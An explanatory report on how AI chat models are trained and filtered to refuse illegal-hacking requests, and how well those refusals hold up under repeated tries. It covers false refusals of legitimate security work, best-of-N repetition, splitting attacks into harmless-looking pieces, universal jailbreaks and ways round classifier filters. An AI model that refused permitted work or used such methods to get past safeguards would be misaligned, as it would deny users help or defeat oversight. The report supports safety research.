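# Can a chat model's refusals to help with illegal hacking be enforced across follow-up prompts?

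## What a refusal is and what reliable enforcement would mean

Chat models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that reply to written messages. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with illegal hacking, and run automated filters that block others. A user who is refused can reword or explain the request, insist, or ask again in a new conversation. Whether the refusal holds depends on how well the safeguards work and on what counts as holding, which people who debate the subject often define differently.

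### Permission

The same technical act can be legal or criminal depending on permission. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) requires the states that join it to outlaw intentional access to a computer system "without right". The official commentary, the *Explanatory Report*, adds that access authorised by the owner, for example to test the system's security, is not a crime. National laws also depend on permission. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the program or data nor has consent from someone who does. It is an offence only if the person knows at the time that the access is unauthorised. In the United States, section 1030 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code covers access "without authorization" and the use of authorised access to get information that is off limits to the user.

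The convention applies the same test to tools. Selling a program made for break-ins is an offence if the seller intends that use, but not if the purpose is authorised testing. Lawmakers had to write it this way because most security knowledge is dual use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers.

A chat message rarely establishes whether the user has permission. The user may own the server, have a contract to test it, or be lying, and the words can be identical in all three cases. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real questions from a public security forum for *Same Request, Different Boundary*, and recorded phrases such as "my server" as claims of authorisation, not as verified permission. Three security experts reviewed every question and discussed the borderline cases, because the answer often depended on missing details about authorisation that no mechanical rule could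 supply. They classed 50 of the 150 questions as ambiguous.

Prosecutors also have to distinguish legitimate security work from crime, but they have better means of doing so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, a 2022 press release, directs them not to charge good-faith security research and warns that calling something research is no "free pass" for people acting in bad faith. Prosecutors can subpoena a contract to check whether the work was authorized, while a model usually has only the text in front of it.

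Stated purpose is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to refuse, yet models rely on it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. The models refused one and carried out the other. The researchers propose that developers ignore stated intent and judge a request's technical substance by how much of an attack the reply would perform, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the task takes, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Lying about intent would then no longer help an attacker, but an owner and an intruder who ask for the same thing would get the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. The researchers also concede that judging requests one at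 a time misses an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces.

### Turns, context and four outcomes

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including earlier turns, files and any memory the service has stored. The same request can therefore reach a model in very different contexts. Opening a new conversation removes the earlier turns, though stored memory may carry over.

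Yang and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, which they illustrate with a user who wants to get past a website's limit on login attempts. In a refusal, the model itself declines to help. In bounded assistance, the reply is useful but deliberately leaves out operational detail; for example, the model might suggest ways to test the limit without evading it. In full compliance, the model supplies the method. In a provider block, the company's filters stop the exchange and the user sees no answer from the model.

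These labels depend on what the user receives, regardless of tone. A reply that gives the method with many warnings still counts as full compliance. Full compliance does not mean that the method works, since Yang and colleagues never tried the instructions on live systems.

Counting only refusals understates how often help is withheld. Yang and colleagues put the 50 ambiguous questions to eight models with no earlier conversation. Of the 400 results, 301 were full compliance, 76 were bounded assistance, 14 were provider blocks and 9 were refusals. Refusals made up about 2% of the results, but the models or their filters held something back in about a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never refused, though filters blocked 10 of its 50 requests. Full help is a defensible answer to many ambiguous questions, so the 301 cases of full compliance should not all be counted as failures.

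### Three meanings of "reliable"

People may want refusals to be consistent. A reasonable version of this demand is that a model should treat the same request the same way when earlier text reveals nothing new about the user's permission or purpose. If a model declines a request in an empty conversation but grants it after some irrelevant chat, its refusal depended on context that should not have mattered. Requiring the same treatment regardless of what came before would be too strong, because a user who has just described a plan to rob an employer has changed the purpose of the next question, and the model should take that into account.

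Resistance to persistence is a separate requirement, which means that a user who keeps trying does not eventually succeed. It is the most important requirement for security because attackers have time and lose almost nothing when a message fails.

Reliable enforcement should also let legitimate users get help. A false refusal is a refusal or block of a legitimate request, and a safeguard that produces many of them is unreliable for an administrator trying to fix a server.

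These demands conflict. A model that refused every security question would be consistent and unaffected by persistence, but useless to defenders. A model that refused a forbidden request 99% of the time in every context would also be consistent, but it would eventually comply if a user kept asking. A model that became stricter after each refusal would resist for longer but be less consistent. Persistence also doesn't prove bad intent, because an administrator who is wrongly refused will rephrase and ask again, just as an attacker does.

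### The arithmetic of persistence

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets help the safeguards should have withheld. It need not work often. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and that tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

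1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten tries, 50% after 69, and 63% after a hundred.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a developer makes each try ten times less likely to get past a safeguard, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries. This helps against a person typing prompts, but only a little against a script. To keep the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds below 1%, the developer needs to reduce the chance for each try to about one in ten thousand.

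Real tries are not independent, so the true success rate can be lower or higher than the simple formula gives. It can be lower because some requests are much less likely to succeed than others. Suppose that out of a hundred forbidden requests, ten succeed on one try in ten and ninety never succeed. The average is still 1% per try, but a tester who tries each request a hundred times will succeed only on the ten easy ones. That is 10% of the requests, far below the formula's 63%. For a given average, any such spread lowers the success rate for the whole set. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose two parameters α and β give an average of α/(α + β). Setting α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 keeps the average at 1% and puts most requests close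 to zero. At least one of a hundred tries then succeeds for about 22% of requests. The simple formula still holds if the tester picks a new request at random for every try.

With such a spread, failures decline roughly as a power of n, more slowly than the exponential decline the simple formula predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that measured success does not follow a clean power law either, so projecting from a hundred tries to a thousand may be unreliable. For an attacker with a single goal, the chance of success depends on the p of that one request, not on the average across requests.

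Repeated tries can become more likely to succeed even when the average success rate of a single try stays the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They sampled 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's choice of words more random. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one. A model with no randomness returns the same reply to the same text, so sending it again gains nothing.

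Tries within one conversation also share a context. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the rate of full compliance with the ambiguous questions was 75.3% when nothing came before them, 57.8% when the conversation already contained two refusals of the same question, and 81.0% after an earlier acceptance. A user who repeats a refused request may therefore lower p with each try, in which case the formula overstates the chance of success. Yang and colleagues wrote the earlier refusals themselves, so the figures measure how such text affects the next answer, not how a real argument between a user and a model unfolds. The user can also leave the refusals behind by opening a new conversation.

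The greatest threat to the defender is an attacker who learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, because p then rises. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 43%, compared with 10% if p stays at 1%. The formula assumes a constant p, so it is a useful guide to scale but not an upper limit.

### What an attack success rate measures

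Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the tester obtained disallowed help. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an "attempt" in published rates generally means a goal, such as one harmful request, for which a tester may send one message or several hundred. Allowing more tries per goal raises the rate even if the model is unchanged.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a research team that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival method against the same Llama 2 model. The team had generated 392 replies to each request with its own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, but had generated only one reply with the rival method. A request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak,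 to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a highly random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the results suggest that much of the success credited to ingenious methods came from repetition.

Tests also differ in the requests they use. Ten of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in that earlier comparison concerned political activities that OpenAI's usage policy was supposed to forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering the other two would not. A high rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety.

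Somebody, or more often another AI model, must then judge each reply, and judges err. If α now stands for the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. One system appears to have a rate of 46% and the other 60%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. The distortion is worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate is about 6%, and most of the replies counted as successes are actually failures.

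*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes that a harm rate always depends on both the model and four features of the test: the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Changing any of these features changes the rate, so rates from different tests are comparable only if all four match, which they seldom do.

Kaur nonetheless argues that tests with no failures are useful. A model that complies on 1% of tries has less than a 5% chance of refusing 299 independent tries in a row, so 299 straight refusals are good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Such tests are much weaker evidence about rarer failures. If a model complies on 0.1% of tries, a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, will show no failures about 59% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding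 at least once.

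## How models are trained to refuse hacking requests

A chat model begins as a base model, which developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Base models have little tendency to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that a base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to about 69% of 330 harmful instructions. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave none. Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages, and each stage rewards something different.

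### Examples and preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies, including refusals of forbidden requests, and adjust it so that those replies become more probable. For a request x and an example reply consisting of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the example, given the request and the part of the reply before it. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the examples, so this stage rewards imitation. Nothing in the formula checks whether the model has learned the reason for a refusal.

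A model trained to imitate refusals can also learn to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divide a typical refusal into a stock statement that the model cannot help and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. After training on complete refusals, a Llama 3.1 model complied with 2% of harmful requests, but with only about 40% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as a question about blowing up a balloon. Training on the rationales alone raised compliance with the harmless requests to 71% on one test and 60% on another. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose to 6% on another. The two versions did about equally well on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, and Kim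 and Kim consider them comparably safe. However, even a small rise in compliance would help a user who can keep trying.

In preference training, human judges compare whole replies to the same request and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation, they adjust the chat model on the compared replies without using a reward model. Either way, the chat model learns to produce replies the judges like, and the judges want replies to be both helpful and harmless. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, warn that too much weight on harmlessness leads to false refusals, while too much on helpfulness lets unsafe detail through.

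AI systems can judge replies in place of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and compares replies according to written principles. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method splits a policy into clauses and scores each reply against them. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) groups both with methods that turn written rules into training data or reward scores.

### Reasoning from written policies

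These methods never give the chat model itself the text of the rules, so it must infer them from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policy before each request and has the model write a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A grader model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Without the policy in the prompt, the model can reproduce the reasoning only if it has learned what the policy contains. Finally, during reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests and the grader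 scores its answers against the policy.

This last stage rewards compliance with written rules. OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than the older GPT-4o at refusing malicious requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. The reward still depends on how another model interprets the policy, so any consistent mistake by that model becomes part of the training.

A user may ask a model to explain a hack or to carry one out, for example by running commands. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has added simulated tasks since the launch of GPT-5.5 to train its models to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful replies. Some of these tasks are based on real cyber-related use.

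### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training examples include few of the requests that a determined attacker would try. In adversarial training, an attacking model generates these requests. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an early attacking model that learned to trick ChatGPT into giving illicit advice. OpenAI rewarded this model when automated judges found that it had succeeded, and also looked for ways to make its attacks more varied. If an attacking model repeated one successful trick, it would earn rewards, but the defending model would learn little.

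In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an attacker model called GPT-Red and a group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a genuine failure. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Without the second condition, a defender could earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI has used earlier versions of this attacker in training since GPT-5.3, and used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6.

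That work targeted prompt injection, which uses planted or conflicting instructions to divert a model from its task, and not requests for forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but a low average can hide a higher failure rate for some kinds of attack. For one class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, OpenAI says only that the success rate is now below 10%, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1.

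OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks, including those used for hacking requests. A model may learn to resist only the attacker used in training, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training.

### From yes or no to safe completions

OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show why this worked badly for dual-use requests. They gave o3, a reasoning model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering question but refused the one with a blunter opening. A yes-or-no choice forces the developer either to turn away legitimate users or to risk giving dangerous detail to malicious ones. Cybersecurity has the same problem, because a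 general explanation is often harmless even when complete working instructions would be dangerous.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted topics it gives bounded assistance in the form of general guidance. If it cannot safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly says why and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

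r = h × s.

Suppose a user asks for a way to break into a server. A complete working attack might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the weakness in general terms and how to fix it might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Of these three, training favours the general explanation, which is the most helpful safe reply. Helpfulness can make up for a small safety violation, though not for a safety score of 0. A reply that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get a higher reward than the general explanation.

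OpenAI changed its refusal policy along with its training. Its models used to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but under the new policy they decide based on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the models also differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the other prompts. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, a category that includes hacking, though the researchers think these extra failures were probably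 less severe. Human reviewers compared the same two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Later research has continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

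Models from several companies now commonly refuse in this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests of many kinds to 16 models. The models complied at least partly in 21% of cases (8% to 38%, depending on the model) and declined in 77%. Filters blocked most of the rest. When models declined, 90% of the refusals were explicit. They gave an ethical or legal reason in 70% of cases, cited their own rules in 6%, and gave no reason in 23%. In 39% of cases they also offered some safer help, which may amount to bounded assistance. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 apologies had almost disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether the user rephrases the request, but they did not test this.

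### Drawing the line by intent or by content

A developer can train a model to refuse hacking requests based on the user's apparent intent or on what the answer would contribute to an attack. However, attackers can disguise their intent, and the content of an answer doesn't show whether the user has permission to test the target system. OpenAI's safe-completion policy combines the two criteria. It is based mainly on content, but the model is also supposed to refuse even general information if the user has clearly expressed harmful intent. The intent rule catches careless attackers, so only the content rule restricts what the model gives to those who hide their intent.

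Linder and colleagues, whose framework ignores stated intent, worked with security experts to collect requests and repeatedly looked for pairs that their draft criteria rated the same but that seemed to deserve different treatment. This produced the framework's five criteria, which the experts rate on these ranges:

| Criterion | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
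| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the reply demonstrates | Non-expert to expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the reply could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask | Extremely rare to extremely common |

A user might supply a company's access policy and ask the model to remove unnecessary permissions. Linder and colleagues rate the offensive risk as negligible, because tightening security does no harm and the model drafts the new policy but does not install it. They expect legitimate users to ask for this occasionally. The model should help, since its reply would contribute almost nothing to an attack.

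A request to scan private program code for common security weaknesses is more ambiguous. Developers often need this, but an intruder with stolen code could ask for the same thing. Linder and colleagues rate its contribution to an attack as minimal, because the reply would show where the weaknesses are but not how to exploit them. If the user also asks for code that exploits them, the contribution becomes "meaningful". If the model is then asked to find and attack targets, it would be carrying out nearly the whole attack. A model developer could allow the scan and refuse the rest without knowing who the user is, but this would also refuse code owners who need a working demonstration to prove that a weakness is real.

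The criteria can also separate similar requests. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a program start automatically on Windows with one to do the same on a Cisco network device. Administrators often need to do this on Windows, and it takes little expertise. The Cisco request is less common, requires more skill and carries more risk, partly because network devices have weaker intrusion detection.

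The framework does not specify how much risk to accept. The strictest of three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. A model following it would refuse to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest standard protections, because the experts rated the risk as medium. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy is too strict. The ratings are also partly subjective, especially those of how often legitimate users make a request, and the researchers have no automatic way to produce them.

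OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that OpenAI's standard policy allows. A user's earlier behaviour can therefore change the answer to an otherwise identical request.

### Why training produces a tendency

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it is more likely to refuse requests like those in the training data. It does not add a rule of the kind used in ordinary software, which checks a condition and always gives the same result for the same input. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service usually picks one partly at random, so the model sometimes fails to refuse even when a refusal is very likely. For requests that differ from the training examples, the probability of refusal depends on how well the model generalises.

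Reinforcement learning also optimizes for a high average reward. If a model complies with a forbidden request once in 10,000 tries and loses one point when it does, the average loss is 0.0001 points per try. Removing the last failures would therefore barely raise the average reward, though a persistent attacker may need only one. A written policy does not guarantee refusal either, because the model has to recall and apply the policy in text that it also generates probabilistically.

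*Jailbroken* (2023) identified two reasons why a model's tendency to refuse fails. The first is that developers train models to be both helpful and safe, and a request can bring these goals into conflict. Safe-completion training addresses this conflict by scoring helpfulness and safety together, but a reply with a small safety violation can still score higher if the violation makes it much more helpful. The paper's second reason is that safety training covers fewer situations than the training that gives a model its general abilities, so a model may understand a request that its safety training did not prepare it for. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found new experimental support for this explanation.

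### Why refusals can be shallow

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly changed the first few words of a reply. They compared chat models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful replies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to a possible next token v after the same text. The sum covers all possible tokens and is zero when the models agree. It was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

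The chat version of Llama 2 opened 96% of its replies to the harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to as low as 2%, although nobody had trained it to refuse. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training did much less to stop a chat model that had already begun to comply.

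Both main training methods encourage models to refuse mainly at the start of a reply. People who write example refusals rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing, so the model seldom sees how to stop partway through. In preference training, the model is scored on its own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful continuations that could be penalised. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a reply starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which made the models more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak. However, anyone with a copy of an openly downloadable model can train its refusals away.

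Research supports the explanation but also shows that developers can reduce the problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that because a base model tends to continue a reply the way it began, training on examples or preferences makes large corrections to the early tokens and leaves the later ones nearly unchanged. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did. The improvement continued well into the reply, with average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) argues that training on policy-based reasoning also goes deeper, but traces remaining unsafe behaviour to the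 base model.

### Refusal inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called directions, that correspond to particular behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depended on one such direction, and that strengthening it made the models refuse even harmless requests. This suggested that a complicated safety policy had produced a fairly simple mechanism inside the models.

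The refusal signal may be simple partly because refusals tend to open with the same stock phrases. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that when thousands of training examples begin with the same few words, they all push the model's activations in a similar way, and that more varied openings can make the signal less simple. If so, the shallow training and the simple signal have a cause in common. Safety behaviour may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research in which as few as 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of the safety effect.

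Later work has revised the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 sets of requests, including harmful ones, incomplete ones and ones beyond a model's abilities. Each set had its own refusal direction, and many were quite different. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how a model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Simply making a model more inclined to refuse will therefore also produce more false refusals.

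Models also seem to represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the internal signal of harm remained. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The two signals had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In that study, refusal depended on signs of harm in two of the four models and on broader moral content in a third. The fourth gave no clear result.

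*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal of harm in a model's activations can become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although the reply itself may not show it. A model can therefore answer a request even when its activations indicate that the request is harmful. This is one reason OpenAI's filters for GPT-6 Astra monitor the model's activations as well as its words.

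## The automated filters around the model

Training makes a model likely to refuse but does not guarantee it, so the companies that offer the most capable models add checks that do not depend on the model refusing. Most of these checks are classifiers, smaller AI systems that label a request or reply as allowed or not. When a classifier stops an exchange, which is called a provider block, the user may never learn whether the model would have refused.

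### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol to find a weakness in a company's server and write a program that exploits it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. It checks only the topic, so it needs little enough computation to run on every conversation. If the topic matches, a slower model called a safety reasoner identifies which kind of threat, if any, the reply would support, and blocks high-risk replies.

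The model may refuse on its own. If it starts to answer, other classifiers monitor its activations as it writes. When these classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the reply. The system ends the answer if that check finds harm and otherwise resumes sending the text.

OpenAI tested the two-stage system on deliberately difficult examples, some of them from real use. It flagged 74.9% of high-risk cybersecurity cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the reply and 80.6% overall. The examples were harder than ordinary traffic, so the system may miss less than a fifth of real attacks. But using both checks caught barely more than checking replies alone. If the two checks had missed cases independently, together they would have caught about 95%. They evidently tend to miss the same cases, so having two checks adds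 much less protection than one might expect. The overall figure for biology was 94.8%. Hacking may be harder to classify because so much of it is dual use, although the two sets of examples also differ.

Review continues after the conversation ends. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, and accounts that pass a threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. OpenAI may then apply stricter filters, limit access to the model's cyber abilities, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models face a similar process. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity. If the organisation labels each of its end users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may instead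 cut off only the user concerned.

How well filters stop a long attack depends heavily on what happens to the attacker's account after a block. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. That is true only if a block sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and half of all tries at each step get past the filters. If every block forces a restart, the chance of getting through all 20 steps in a row is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If the attacker can retry the failed step, the attack takes about 40 tries on average. Even if every block led to a ban, an attacker who could open a new account and resume from the last completed step would need about 20 new accounts. The effort then grows in proportion to the number of steps and depends mainly on how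 hard accounts are to replace. A universal jailbreak, which works for a wide range of harmful requests, avoids most of this effort, so developers put most of their testing effort into finding such jailbreaks first.

### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are trained, starting with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests and replies for every category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new jailbreaks. Anthropic also includes ordinary harmless requests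 so that the classifiers learn to recognize legitimate use. To cover a new threat, the developers edit the list and generate new training data.

One classifier reads the request and a second reads the reply as the model produces it. After each token t, the second classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the complete reply will be harmful. Training mainly reduces the loss

−Σ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

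where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. Because the sum covers every token, the classifier earns a lower loss by recognising a harmful reply early. The service cuts the reply off as soon as pₜ passes a chosen threshold.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attempt (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report initially seemed to, but it had benefited from a fault that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The prototype also blocked about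 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a real product.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different layers switched on. With only the model's own safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Only 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, probably because many attackers had changed the question to get around the filters. On these prompts, at least, the filters provided nearly all the protection.

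Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports a test of a later, more practical version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

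The same post describes a public challenge that shows how poorly an average predicts the results of persistent attempts. Over seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader showed participants when they had succeeded, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in normal operation.

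### Checking the whole exchange and the model's activations

Attackers got past the first classifiers by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither the request nor the reply looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate checks on requests and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request that led to it. This increased compute use by half. To reduce it, the researchers first screened exchanges with a classifier that needs less compute and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first stage can have many false alarms because the exchanges it flags are checked again instead of being blocked.

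The final version replaces the cheap first stage with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Its basic form is

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations at a given token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running even a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the scores of the probe and a separate classifier in nearly equal parts.

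The probe and the separate classifier work well together because their mistakes are more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. OpenAI's prompt and reply checks seem to lack that independence. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is harder for attackers to manipulate than its output.

Testers tried to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is a single attack that got substantial answers to more than five of them.

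| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Added computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
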